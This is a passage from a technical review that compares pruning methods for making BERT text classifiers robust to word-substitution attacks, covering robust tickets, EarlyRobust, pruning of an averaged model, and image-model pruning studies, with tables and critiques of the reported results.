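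With ten passes of fine-tuning instead of three, the full network on SST-2 reached 27.5%, slightly above the ticket. Zheng and colleagues take results like this as a sign that the pre-trained values of some weights reduce robustness. But they do not report scores for fine-tuned BERT or the ticket after ten passes. When Xi and colleagues trained plain BERT for that long, it scored 17.9% on SST-2 and 28.6% on AG News, where it did better than the network with replaced values. Scores from different papers are hard to compare, but extra training might account for much of the improvement.

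### Robustness rises, then falls

Zheng and colleagues also measured accuracy under TextFooler across the full range of sparsities. Clean accuracy declined slowly as they removed more weights. Robustness rose at first, then fell beyond a certain sparsity, though it stayed above that of ordinary tickets. When they removed most of the weights, the robust ticket became about as easy to attack as an ordinary one.

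On IMDB, the score rose from 12.2% at zero sparsity to 55.6% at 20% sparsity. The zero-sparsity "ticket" is fine-tuned BERT, because the mask removes nothing and the weights start from their pre-trained values. The best sparsity differed between datasets, and the robustness curves were more jagged than the accuracy curves. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the jaggedness comes from the gap between the adversarial loss and real text attacks.

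The two opposed expectations about pruning could both be right at different points on this curve. Pruning may first remove weights that attacks exploit. Once those are gone, it has to remove weights that help the model recognise unfamiliar wording.

*Towards Robust Pruning* (2023) focuses on the later phases. It criticises existing methods for requiring retraining and for struggling to improve robustness as sparsity increases. Its proposal is based on the idea that a language model's robustness is proportional to how much pre-trained knowledge it contains. That would explain why robustness falls at high sparsity, but it does not easily explain the rise, since removing a fifth of BERT's weights cannot add pre-trained knowledge. Pre-trained knowledge could still be part of the explanation if the pruned network forgets less during fine-tuning, but the ticket experiments did not measure forgetting.

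### Why is the ticket still robust after ordinary fine-tuning?

The last step of the method trains on unaltered reviews with the usual loss. If ordinary fine-tuning makes BERT fragile, it might make the ticket fragile too.

Fine-tuning cannot restore the weights that the mask removed. If those weights linked single words such as "contrived" almost directly to a label, the model has to learn from broader evidence, which is more likely to remain when the wording changes.

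The mask can also store a lot of information from the adversarial search. There are so many ways to choose 20% of 85 million weights that recording one choice takes about 61 million bits, or nearly 8 megabytes. Both ticket methods choose a mask for each task using that task's labelled examples and an adversarial loss, although Xi and colleagues describe the robustness of their own tickets as "inborn". Choosing a mask is a form of training even when the weights never change, as Liu and colleagues' work on dataset bias showed.

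The ablations fit this account, since a mask chosen at random or without the adversarial loss gave no protection, but they do not show what the removed weights did. Zheng and colleagues looked only at how many weights survived in each part of the network. On the film-review and news datasets, the mask removed more from the upper layers than from the lower ones, but on the question and inference tasks it pruned the layers more evenly. Zheng and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that BERT's lower layers represent the surface of a text, its middle layers syntax and its upper layers meaning. If that holds for these models, many of the weights removed from the film-review classifiers came from layers that handle meaning, which counts slightly against the idea that resisting synonyms depends on keeping as much knowledge of meaning as possible.

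*Subspace Defense* suggests a more specific mechanism. It examines the 768 numbers, or features, that BERT passes to the classifier for each SST-2 text. The features of unaltered texts vary mostly along a small number of directions, and the changes caused by an attack lie mostly along a different small number. Projecting an attacked text's features onto the first set of directions removes much of the attack's effect. The defence adds a layer that learns which directions to keep, and it worked best with 5 to 10. On IMDB under TextFooler, it scored 78.6% with adversarial training and 45.5% without. A robust ticket might work in a similar way, by cutting weights that carry an attack's changes to the classifier. The paper does not test this, and on QQP the ticket scored 47.2%, compared with 34.1% for the projection.

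Finally, some of the ticket's apparent robustness could come from overconfidence. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) divided the raw scores of a DeBERTa film-review classifier by a very small number before converting them to probabilities. This cannot change which label scores highest, so the classifier gave every text the same label as before. Yet accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, and most of the gain disappeared when the attacker rescaled the scores.

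Raina and colleagues found that this can also happen by accident. Normalising the gradients during PGD training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 19.9% to 58.0%, again by making the classifier overconfident. The ticket's last stage is ordinary fine-tuning, so there is no particular reason to expect the same overconfidence, and random or ordinary tickets gained nothing from the same training. But Zheng and colleagues do not report the ticket's confidence or rescale its scores before attacking it.

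On IMDB, the three attacks left fine-tuned BERT with very different accuracies, from 7.8% to 25.8%, but left the robust ticket with 55.2%, 55.6% and 57.6%. Such similar results are strange because the attacks choose replacements in different ways. Perhaps about half of the reviews contain so much evidence for the right label that no permitted set of changes can flip the prediction. Or perhaps the classifier's scores on those reviews give none of the attacks any useful feedback. Similar accuracies across attacks are not a reliable sign of overconfidence, since the four attacks on the overconfident DeBERTa left it with accuracies from 37.7% to 65.6%. Rescaling the ticket's scores and rerunning the same attacks would help to separate the two explanations without any retraining.

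## Pruning early to make adversarial training cheaper

In Xi and colleagues' tests on film reviews, searching for a robust ticket's mask and fine-tuning the ticket took about two and a half times as long as PGD training, which is already slow. The finished ticket also gains little speed on ordinary hardware, because the mask removes single weights. Their own method, EarlyRobust, addresses both problems by running adversarial training for a fraction of one pass through the data, removing whole attention heads and neurons, and fine-tuning the rest on unaltered text.

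### Masks that settle early

The idea of pruning early comes from work on image classifiers. In *Drawing early-bird tickets*, You, Li and colleagues (2019) pruned networks at different points in a training run of 160 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and retrained each pruned network. Networks pruned as early as the 20th epoch reached high accuracy, and some beat those pruned at the end. The researchers relate this to evidence that training first establishes which connections matter and afterwards mostly adjusts their strength.

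In *EarlyBERT*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to BERT. After a search lasting 0.2 epochs, they removed a third of the attention heads and 40% of the feed-forward neurons. Training, including the search, took 40% to 45% less time, partly because they fine-tuned the smaller model for two epochs instead of three. Accuracy fell by between 0.3 and 1.4 points on four language tasks. They did not test resistance to attacks. When Xi and colleagues ran the method on IMDB, the model kept 3.4% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 11.8% for ordinary fine-tuned BERT.

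EarlyRobust uses adversarial training while searching for the attention heads and neurons to keep. Xi and colleagues found that during this training, the pattern of important heads and neurons settles after 0.15 to 0.3 epochs, long before the weights do.

### The algorithm

1. Attach a trainable coefficient to each of BERT-base's 144 heads and 36,864 feed-forward neurons. The coefficient multiplies whatever the head or neuron outputs.
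2. Train the weights and coefficients together on perturbed embeddings, using FreeLB with five gradient steps and a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero.
3. Every 0.05 epochs, rank the coefficients, note which heads and neurons pruning would remove at that point, and compare this mask with the previous one.
4. Stop when five comparisons in a row give a distance below 0.1, for the heads and for the neurons.
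5. Remove the heads and neurons with the smallest coefficients. A sixth of the heads go, and between 20% and 40% of the neurons, depending on the dataset.
6. Return the surviving weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tune for ten epochs on unaltered text with the ordinary loss.

The search in step 2 minimises

$$\min_{\theta,c}\;L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,c)+\lambda_H\|c_H\|_1+\lambda_F\|c_F\|_1$$

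where *L*<sub>adv</sub> is the worst-case loss from adversarial training, *c<sub>H</sub>* holds the coefficients of the heads and *c<sub>F</sub>* those of the neurons. The L1 norm, written ‖·‖₁, adds up their absolute values, and the two λs set how much the penalty counts. Zheng and colleagues had frozen the weights θ while they searched for robust tickets. Here the weights move as well, so each coefficient reflects how useful a head or neuron is to a network that is learning to resist perturbations. The program then throws those weights away and keeps only the mask.

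### Measuring how much a mask has changed

The distance between two masks is the fraction of entries in which they differ, or the normalized Hamming distance. Suppose a model will lose two of its ten heads. Heads 3 and 7 have the smallest coefficients after 0.05 epochs, and heads 3 and 9 do after 0.10 epochs. The two masks differ in the entries for heads 7 and 9, so the distance between them is 0.2.

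| Epochs | Mask | Heads to remove | Distance from previous mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1101110111 | 3 and 7 | – |
| 0.10 | 1101111101 | 3 and 9 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 1101111101 | 3 and 9 | 0 |

The first two masks differ at heads 7 and 9, so the distance between them is 2/10. If the mask then stopped changing, the search would end at 0.35 epochs, when the fifth distance below 0.1 is recorded. Five comparisons span at least 0.25 epochs, so the figure of 0.15 must refer to when the pattern settles, not when the search ends.

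With ten heads, only an unchanged mask passes the test, but the test is looser for BERT, which has 144. Swapping one pruned head for another changes two mask entries, so seven swaps give a distance of 14/144, or 0.097. That still counts as stable, although seven is more than a quarter of the 24 heads to be pruned. Two masks chosen at random would be about 0.28 apart.

The rule also compares each mask only with the one before it, so a slowly drifting mask could satisfy it. Xi and colleagues' plot of the distances between masks at all pairs of training steps suggests that this is not a serious problem, since the masks stay close to each other once they settle. Lowering the threshold improved robustness until the threshold reached about 0.1.

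### Why whole heads and neurons save time

Each feed-forward block in BERT-base multiplies a word's 768 numbers by a 768 × 3,072 matrix, then uses a 3,072 × 768 matrix to get back to 768 numbers. Removing a neuron deletes one column of the first matrix and one row of the second, 1,536 weights in all. Removing 40% of a layer's neurons therefore cuts the block's multiplications per word from 4.7 million to about 2.8 million. If the same number of weights were instead set to zero at scattered positions in the two matrices, ordinary hardware would still carry out all 4.7 million.

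Each attention head has four 64 × 768 matrices, or 196,608 weights. On IMDB, EarlyRobust removes 24 heads and 40% of the neurons, which together hold about 27 million of the 85 million weights outside the embeddings, for a sparsity of 32%. This reduces computation during training and each time the classifier processes a text afterwards.

Removing larger pieces of a model can reduce accuracy more than removing individual weights. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, Chen and colleagues compare EarlyBERT with an earlier method that removed 40% of BERT's individual weights. The earlier method lost 0.4 points but took six times as long as ordinary training, because it pruned in repeated rounds. EarlyBERT lost 1.37 points and took 0.76 times as long as ordinary training.

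### Speed and robustness

The table gives accuracy under attack and training speed relative to PGD, counting search time. Every method used ten epochs of fine-tuning or training.

| Dataset | Method | Speed | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Fine-tuning | 9.4× | 11.8% | 7.8% | 23.2% |
| IMDB | PGD | 1.0× | 30.2% | 21.8% | 41.6% |
| IMDB | FreeLB | 1.2× | 35.0% | 29.0% | 53.0% |
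| IMDB | Robust ticket | 0.4× | 58.6% | 58.0% | 63.6% |
| IMDB | **EarlyRobust** | 12.6× | 63.8% | 63.0% | 63.8% |
| SST-2 | Fine-tuning | 10.1× | 17.9% | 13.3% | 40.6% |
| SST-2 | PGD | 1.0× | 18.1% | 13.4% | 44.2% |
| SST-2 | FreeLB | 1.4× | 29.4% | 23.8% | 49.7% |
| SST-2 | Robust ticket | 0.4× | 28.6% | 20.8% | 43.1% |
| SST-2 | **EarlyRobust** | 13.7× | 28.8% | 22.7% | 46.3% |
| AG News | Fine-tuning | 6.8× | 28.6% | 17.6% | 45.2% |
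| AG News | PGD | 1.0× | 36.8% | 21.6% | 56.4% |
| AG News | FreeLB | 1.3× | 34.8% | 20.4% | 54.2% |
| AG News | Robust ticket | 0.4× | 35.2% | 21.8% | 49.0% |
| AG News | **EarlyRobust** | 7.0× | 41.0% | 32.2% | 50.0% |

EarlyRobust trained 7.0 to 13.7 times faster than PGD, but ordinary fine-tuning was also 6.8 to 10.1 times faster than PGD. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from ending adversarial training after the search. If ten epochs of fine-tuning on IMDB took 100 minutes, PGD would take 940 minutes and EarlyRobust about 75. On AG News, where it removes the fewest neurons, EarlyRobust was only 3% faster than fine-tuning.

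The size of the speed-up also depends on how slow the PGD baseline is. Xi and colleagues list five gradient steps for their own search but do not give the number for PGD. PGD took 10.1 times as long as fine-tuning on SST-2 here, but 6.3 times as long in Wang and Lin's benchmark, which used RoBERTa instead of BERT. The speed-up would be smaller still if the baseline reached its full robustness in fewer than ten epochs.

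Still, any robustness gained in the time ordinary fine-tuning takes is useful. On IMDB, EarlyRobust scored 63.8% under TextFooler, more than twice PGD's 30.2%. Its 5.2-point lead over the much slower robust ticket is less certain, because it amounts to 26 of 500 reviews and could be due to chance. Under TextBugger, the two differ by a single review.

On SST-2, FreeLB beat EarlyRobust under all three attacks, by 0.6 points under TextFooler, 1.1 under BERT-Attack and 3.4 under TextBugger. Each gap is within sampling error, but all three favour FreeLB. On AG News, PGD and FreeLB both beat EarlyRobust under TextBugger, PGD by 6.4 points. TextBugger is the only one of the three attacks that misspells words, so EarlyRobust's ticket may be more robust to synonyms than to typos. The original robust ticket also did worst relative to its rivals under TextBugger on SST-2.

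Xi and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on two harder tasks. Under TextFooler, EarlyRobust scored 18.8% on QNLI and 32.6% on QQP, ahead of FreeLB's 12.8% and 27.4%. They left out the robust ticket, which had beaten FreeLB by almost 20 points on QQP in its own paper. Settings differ between the papers, but the robust ticket, though slower, may well be the better defence on QQP.

The three IMDB scores for EarlyRobust are almost identical, as they were for the robust ticket, and Xi and colleagues did not test for overconfidence either.

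### What the search contributes

The ablations give accuracy under TextFooler after removing or replacing one part of the method.

| Version | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 11.8% | 17.9% | 28.6% |
| EarlyRobust | 63.8% | 28.8% | 41.0% |
| No adversarial loss in the search | 6.4% | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| No penalty on the coefficients | 31.2% | 8.5% | 31.2% |
| Heads and neurons removed at random | 6.2% | 9.1% | 19.4% |
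| Ticket's mask, but random starting weights | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Nothing removed, but the weights outside the ticket start at random values | 4.0% | 20.0% | 36.6% |

Without the adversarial loss, the ticket performed worse than unpruned BERT on IMDB and SST-2. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a short search on perturbed text, although the final training uses no perturbations.

The penalty has a surprisingly large effect. It pulls every positive coefficient down by the same amount, which would not directly change their order under the plain gradient step in the paper's pseudocode. But the optimisers normally used for BERT, such as AdamW, divide each step by the recent size of that coefficient's gradient. The coefficient of a head that hardly affects the loss would then shrink almost as fast as a useful head's could grow, which would change the ranking. This may explain the result,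 but the paper does not investigate it.

The last row separates the effect of removing weights from the effect of replacing their pre-trained values. On AG News, replacing the values gave 8.0 of the 12.4 points that EarlyRobust gained over fine-tuned BERT. On SST-2 it gave 2.1 of 10.9, and on IMDB it made the classifier easier to attack than before. The original robust ticket showed the same contrast between IMDB and AG News, so the large IMDB gains seem to require a smaller network.

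A mask over heads and neurons can also store far less information than one over individual weights. Recording which heads and neurons EarlyRobust prunes on IMDB takes about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes, while the robust ticket's mask takes nearly 8 megabytes. EarlyRobust did at least as well as the robust ticket on IMDB, so what the adversarial search finds on that dataset must be fairly simple.

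### Global and layer-by-layer pruning

One candidate is how much to remove from each layer. EarlyRobust prunes globally, ranking all the neurons in the network together and all the heads together, so one layer can lose many more than another. It keeps at least one head in every layer, because the network can't be trained if a layer loses all of them. Layer-by-layer pruning ranks the neurons and heads within each layer and removes the same share from each. Xi and colleagues tried each combination against the TextFooler attack.

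| Neurons | Heads | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer | Layer by layer | 1.2% | 11.7% | 36.8% |
| Layer by layer | Global | 35.4% | 12.0% | 38.4% |
| Global | Layer by layer | 56.0% | 24.3% | 39.6% |
| Global | Global | 63.8% | 28.8% | 41.0% |

On IMDB, accuracy under attack rose from 1.2% to 63.8% while clean accuracy stayed between 91.4% and 91.7%, so a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have no reason to prefer either version. Chen and colleagues were in roughly that position when they compared pruning methods for EarlyBERT. When they removed 40% of the neurons, global pruning averaged 88.23% on four tasks and layer-by-layer pruning averaged 88.22%. They chose layer-by-layer pruning for the attention heads, partly to avoid removing every head in a layer.

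EarlyRobust learned masks that pruned the layers unevenly. On SST-2, it removed heads mainly from the lower layers and neurons mainly from the upper ones. The pattern varied a lot between datasets, so a developer could not simply copy it from one task to another.

Robustness probably depends on which heads and neurons are removed from each layer, as well as how many. Zheng and colleagues tested this for single weights by keeping the number in each layer the same but choosing them at random, and the resulting tickets were no more robust than fine-tuned BERT. Xi and colleagues do not say whether their random tickets kept EarlyRobust's number of heads and neurons in each layer, which an equivalent test would require.

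### How far the pruning can go

As Xi and colleagues removed more heads or neurons, clean accuracy declined gradually, while robustness rose at first and then dropped sharply. They recommend removing between a sixth and a quarter of the heads and 20% to 40% of the neurons, and they list the low sparsity as a limitation. Even the IMDB ticket keeps about three quarters of the model, counting the embeddings, so EarlyRobust is more useful for saving training time than for making BERT small.

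*Towards Robust Pruning* makes the same criticism of both ticket methods but tests only the slower one. That method's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB was 55.7% at up to 30% sparsity, 31.5% at 50% and 6.5% at 87.5%. EarlyRobust prunes more coarsely, removing whole components, so there is little reason to expect it to keep its accuracy better as sparsity rises.

### Early tickets in other work

*Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study of image classifiers, reversed the order of the two stages. It drew the early ticket from ordinary training, which takes less computation, and then trained the ticket adversarially. Its stopping rule is stricter because all the recent masks have to be close to each other. The paper's sparse training methods, some of which kept changing the mask during training, saved 80% to 88% of the computation and raised accuracy under attack by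 at most 0.6 points. They also considerably reduced the gap between robustness on training images and on test images.

These results are compatible with EarlyRobust's ablations. An image ticket can gain robustness from adversarial training after pruning, so its mask only has to preserve a network that trains well. EarlyRobust does no adversarial training after pruning, so the mask is the only way its adversarial search can make the final network robust. Nobody seems to have tried the image method on BERT by drawing an EarlyBERT ticket and training it with FreeLB. This would lose most of the speed-up but might do better on SST-2, where FreeLB already beats EarlyRobust.

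Later work has mainly used early tickets for other purposes. *Early Transformers* (2024) and *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) use them to reduce the computation needed for ordinary training, the second in models that generate images. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a defence against unwanted fine-tuning. The developer picks an early ticket after a short warm-up, trains only its weights for the rest of pre-training, and keeps the mask secret to make the released model hard for others to adapt.

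Si and colleagues' work on pruning chat models is closer in aim, but it starts from a finished model and involves no early search. It is not yet known whether masks settle as quickly during adversarial training of a model with billions of parameters. The answer matters more for such models than it did for BERT, because each extra epoch takes far more compute.

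## Pruning a model that is already robust

Both ticket methods use an adversarial loss to choose a mask, then train what remains on ordinary text. A developer can also make the full model robust first, then remove weights while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. Jianwei Li and three colleagues (2023) did this with BERT in *Towards Robust Pruning*.

When pruning, Li's team tries only to keep each layer's output the same as before, using no labels, attacked text or retraining. Zheng and colleagues found that a mask learned without the adversarial loss was worse than no mask, which seems to conflict with this approach. But they had trained that mask to classify ordinary text well, whereas Li's team tries to copy a model that already resists attacks.

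### Averaging in place of adversarial training

To make the full model robust, the team averages the weights of several fine-tuned models instead of putting one model through adversarial training. They fine-tune ten copies of BERT with different learning rates, optimisers, random seeds and training lengths. They then combine some of the copies:

1. Attack each copy and sort the copies by accuracy under attack.
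2. Start the average with the most robust copy.
3. Add the next copy, and keep it only if the average does at least as well under attack as before.
4. Repeat step 3 to the end of the list.

Averaging the copies weight by weight gives a single model of the usual size. For example, a weight that is 0.2 in one copy and 0.4 in another becomes 0.3. Under the TextFooler attack, the averaged model kept 30.4% accuracy on SST-2, 48.5% on AG News and 44.4% on IMDB, compared with 28.3%, 37.8% and 36.2% for FreeLB.

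Averaging replaces adversarial training as the step that produces the robust model, but adversarial training probably still contributes. The paper labels five of the ten copies "adt" in its list of settings. It doesn't define the term, but it gives the same label to a pruned model that it elsewhere describes as trained with FreeLB. Those five would probably rank near the top of the sorted list. The team does not report which copies went into the average, or try averaging only the other five.

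The work on images that inspired this step also relied on adversarial training. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned copies of an already robust image classifier against different kinds of perturbation, then averaged them. Some averages resisted one kind slightly better than the copy trained for it. Against three kinds at once, the best average scored 42.0%, while a model trained on all three scored 47.2%. Croce and colleagues add that short adversarial fine-tuning does not work well when it starts from an ordinary classifier. Their results therefore show that averaging can combine robustness from several models, but not that it can make ordinary models robust.

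### Which weight to remove

Unlike magnitude pruning, the rule in *Towards Robust Pruning* takes into account how strongly each weight's input is active and whether another weight could compensate for its removal. The rule comes from *Optimal Brain Compression* (Frantar, 2022), which gives an efficient version of an older method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, for compressing a trained model using a small set of sample inputs.

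For one neuron with weights *w*, let each column of *X* hold the inputs that the neuron receives from one sample text, and let *H* = *XX*<sup>T</sup>. Up to a factor of two, *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the squared error in the neuron's output. Removing weight *p* and adjusting the others as well as possible costs

$$\frac{w_p^2}{[H^{-1}]_{pp}},\qquad\text{with the adjustment}\qquad w\leftarrow w-\frac{w_p}{[H^{-1}]_{pp}}\,H^{-1}_{:,p}$$

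where *H*<sup>−1</sup><sub>:,p</sub> is column *p* of the inverse. The program removes the weight with the lowest cost, makes the adjustment and repeats.

Suppose a neuron has the weights (1, 1.2). Text A sends it the inputs (1, 1) and text B sends it (1, 0). Then

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The pruning score is 1²/1 = 1 for the first weight and 1.2²/2 = 0.72 for the second, so the method removes the second weight, which has the lower score despite being larger. The adjustment then subtracts 0.6 × (−1, 2) from the weights (1, 1.2), which leaves (1.6, 0).

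| Choice | Weights | Output on A | Output on B | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | (1, 1.2) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Remove the larger weight and adjust | (1.6, 0) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| Remove the smaller weight and adjust | (0, 2.2) | 2.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Magnitude pruning, no adjustment | (0, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0 | 2 |

Magnitude pruning would have removed the smaller weight. But the first input is active on both texts, so the first weight can partly compensate for removing the second. If the first weight were removed instead, the second could not compensate on text B, because the second input is zero there.

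Removing a weight affects only its own neuron's output, so the calculation can treat each neuron separately, which keeps it manageable. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 neurons, this requires a matrix with 589,824 entries, whereas a single matrix covering every weight would have about 348 billion.

### Correcting errors from earlier layers

The basic rule treats each layer independently. But pruning the first layer slightly changes the inputs to the second, and the errors can build up through BERT's twelve layers. Li's team therefore makes two corrections before pruning each later layer.

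The program first recalculates *H* from the inputs that the layer now receives. It then refits the layer's weights, before removing any, so that the new inputs give the old outputs as nearly as possible:

$$\bar W=(\hat X^{T}\hat X)^{-1}\hat X^{T}Y$$

Here *X̂* holds the changed inputs, with one row for each input vector, and *Y* holds the layer's original outputs. For example, a weight of 2 with an input of 1 gives an output of 2. If earlier pruning has reduced the input to 0.8, the refitted weight is 2.5, which restores the output to 2. With many inputs, the formula finds the weights that bring the outputs as close as possible to the originals overall. The program also refits the final classification layer but does not prune it.

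The paper's ablations replace the whole pruning method at once, so they do not show how much these corrections add to the basic rule.

### Results by sparsity

The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under TextFooler. "Copying" stands for the team's pruning method, applied to the averaged model.

| Model | Sparsity | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0% | 92.3 / 12.7% | 94.7 / 19.1% | 95.1 / 7.4% |
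| Averaged model | 0% | 91.4 / 30.4% | 94.4 / 48.5% | 95.2 / 44.4% |
| **Copying** | 30% | 90.2 / 42.3% | 93.8 / 48.6% | 94.6 / 57.3% |
| Robust ticket | 30% | 90.8 / 28.9% | 94.9 / 33.4% | 92.1 / 55.7% |
| **Copying** | 50% | 88.3 / 43.1% | 93.4 / 48.5% | 94.2 / 53.2% |
| Robust ticket | 50% | 90.5 / 24.8% | 94.8 / 28.8% | 93.2 / 31.5% |
| EarlyRobust | 50% | 91.2 / 15.6% | 94.1 / 28.4% | 90.7 / 33.2% |
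| **Copying** | 87.5% | 85.6 / 37.6% | 92.4 / 41.3% | 91.6 / 35.6% |
| Robust ticket | 87.5% | 85.2 / 7.8% | 91.8 / 8.3% | 89.2 / 6.5% |

The method's clearest advantage is at high sparsity. With seven eighths of the weights removed, it kept between 35% and 42% accuracy under attack, while the robust ticket kept less than 9%. At 50% sparsity, it also beat both the robust ticket and EarlyRobust under TextBugger and BERT-Attack on all three datasets. On SST-2 under BERT-Attack, it scored 52.0%, compared with 28.3% for the robust ticket and 30.2% for EarlyRobust. Results were similar on BERT-large, which has about 330 million parameters. At 50% sparsity, the pruned model scored 55.8% on IMDB under TextFooler, while the robust ticket scored 31.9%.

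The lead is less consistent at low sparsity. On IMDB at 30%, the method beat the robust ticket by 1.6 points, or 8 of the 500 reviews, which could easily be chance. The comparison at 50% also tests both tickets at a higher sparsity than suited them. EarlyRobust scored 63.8% on IMDB at 32% sparsity in its own paper, which is higher than any IMDB score in the table, although the two papers' scores may not be comparable.

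Li's team also tested a "structured" version, which keeps 32 of every 64 consecutive weights. It scored 53.4% on IMDB, almost the same as the unstructured version. Unlike EarlyRobust, it doesn't remove whole heads or neurons, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work if it did.

Other pruning methods did badly even when they started from the same averaged model. With iterative magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity, accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 4.8%. This method retrains the network as it prunes, so ordinary retraining may have undone some of the robustness. But ordinary retraining can't explain the whole drop, because retraining with FreeLB instead raised accuracy only to 7.9%, compared with 28.3% for FreeLB without pruning.

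The copying method and the tickets differ in several ways at once, including the starting model, the removal rule and whether training follows pruning. A missing test is to prune an ordinary fine-tuned BERT with the copying method, which would show how much of the result depends on the averaged model.

### What the pruning costs

Pruning takes fairly little data and computing power. It needs 256 to 1,024 sample sentences and ran on a single graphics card, one layer at a time to save memory. Using more sentences improved both accuracy and robustness up to a point.

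*Towards Robust Pruning* estimates that pruning a fraction *s* of the weights in a layer with *d*<sub>in</sub> inputs and *d*<sub>out</sub> outputs takes work proportional to *s* *d*<sub>in</sub>³*d*<sub>out</sub>. Training the layer on *T* tokens (words or word fragments) takes work proportional to *T* *d*<sub>in</sub>*d*<sub>out</sub>. Ignoring constant factors, the two are equal when *T* = *s* *d*<sub>in</sub>². Removing half the weights from one of BERT-base's layers with 768 inputs therefore takes about as much work as training it on 295,000 tokens. For a layer with 3,072 inputs, the figure is 4.7 million.

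The amount grows with the square of the layer's width, and the team warns that the method may not be feasible for models with billions of parameters. This limit may not be strict, because *SparseGPT* (2023), by the researchers who developed the removal rule, prunes much larger language models in one pass.

Preparing the averaged model takes far more work than pruning it. The ten copies train for 173 epochs in total, 120 of them for the copies marked "adt". The team must also attack every copy to sort the list, and attack again each time it tries a new average. "No retraining" accurately describes the pruning step, but a developer who doesn't already have a robust model would save little overall.

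### Does robustness depend on pre-trained knowledge?

Li's team claims that the robustness of a pruned language model is "directly proportional" to how much pre-trained knowledge it keeps. They argue that without that knowledge, the model treats a substitute word as just a number in its dictionary. Proportionality would mean that a model with half as much knowledge is half as robust. Testing this would require a way to measure knowledge and many models with different amounts of it.

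The team took an ordinary sentence and an attacked version of it, and compared the full model's internal representation of each with those of two pruned models, both at 50% sparsity. In the last layer, the team's own pruned model was 0.22 away from the full model on the ordinary sentence and 0.03 away on the attacked one. A model made by magnitude pruning and adversarial training was about 0.69 away on both. The team's model was also closer in every earlier layer.

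Of the two pruned models, the more robust one was also more similar to the full model, but two models are too few to show that robustness is proportional to similarity. Even the correlation is weak evidence, because the team chose attacked sentences that their own model classified correctly and the others got wrong. The copying method is also designed to keep each layer's output close to the original, so small distances mainly confirm that it worked as intended. The full model here is the averaged one, after fine-tuning on film reviews, so similarity to it doesn't show that a pruned model kept what BERT learned in pre-training.

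The sparsity results contradict strict proportionality. On SST-2, removing half of the averaged model's weights raised its accuracy under attack from 30.4% to 43.1%, a gain much too large to be sampling error on 872 texts. If proportionality held strictly, the unpruned model would be the most robust, because its distance from itself is zero and so it keeps everything by the distance measure. On AG News, robustness stayed the same up to 50% sparsity and then fell.

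The team attributes the rise to a regularising effect of sparsity, in which a smaller model has less room to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. This explanation fits only part of the evidence on shortcut learning, since magnitude pruning made shortcuts worse. Alternatively, refitting the classification layer may have changed the scale of its scores and given TextFooler poorer feedback, but the team did not test for that.

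A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Robustness falls on all three datasets between 50% and 87.5% sparsity, and the loss of knowledge about word meanings could be the reason. To test this, researchers could prune one model to many sparsities by several methods, measure how well each version still predicts missing words or recognises synonyms, and compare those scores with accuracy under attack.

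### Pruning before, during or after robust training

*Adversarial pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compares the order of pruning and robust training more broadly, across 26 methods from research on images. Fifteen prune after robust training and then usually fine-tune the network. Six prune before it, as lottery-ticket methods do. The other five prune during training and can restore weights they removed earlier.

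Piras and colleagues re-tested 11 of the methods with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that adjust their own settings. The table gives accuracy under attack for unstructured pruning of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. It leaves out two methods whose published results the researchers could not reproduce.

| When it prunes | Method | Before pruning | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
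|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After | HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| After | HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| After | RADMM | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| After | PwoA | 49.5% | 45.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |
| During | FlyingBird | – | 46.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| During | TwinRep | – | 42.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% |
| Before | RobustBird | – | 43.4% | 44.6% | 37.1% |
| Before | Li20 | – | 41.3% | 39.3% | 31.4% |

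Whether a method prunes before, during or after training explains little of the difference in scores by itself. At 95% sparsity, methods that prune after training scored 41.3% to 45.7%, those that prune during training scored 41.5% to 46.1%, and those that prune before training scored 39.3% to 44.6%. Some of the remaining differences come from the starting models. HARP began with a full network that was 5 points more robust than RADMM's, so its higher final score doesn't prove that it prunes better.

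PwoA is the closest of these methods to copying a robust BERT, because it trains the pruned network to imitate the robust full one. It started from the same full network as HARP and matched HARP at 90% sparsity, but was 16 points behind at 99%. HARP uses adversarial training after pruning and also chooses how much to remove from each layer, so imitation may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, the result suggests that copying could fail at sparsities higher than the 87.5% tested on BERT.

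HARP and FlyingBird were the only methods to keep accuracy under attack above 40% at 99% sparsity, and both optimise the sparsity of each layer. To test whether this matters, the researchers combined plain magnitude pruning with a formula that takes little compute to set each layer's sparsity. At 99% overall sparsity, accuracy under attack rose from 30.0% to 37.0%, which beat several far more complicated methods.

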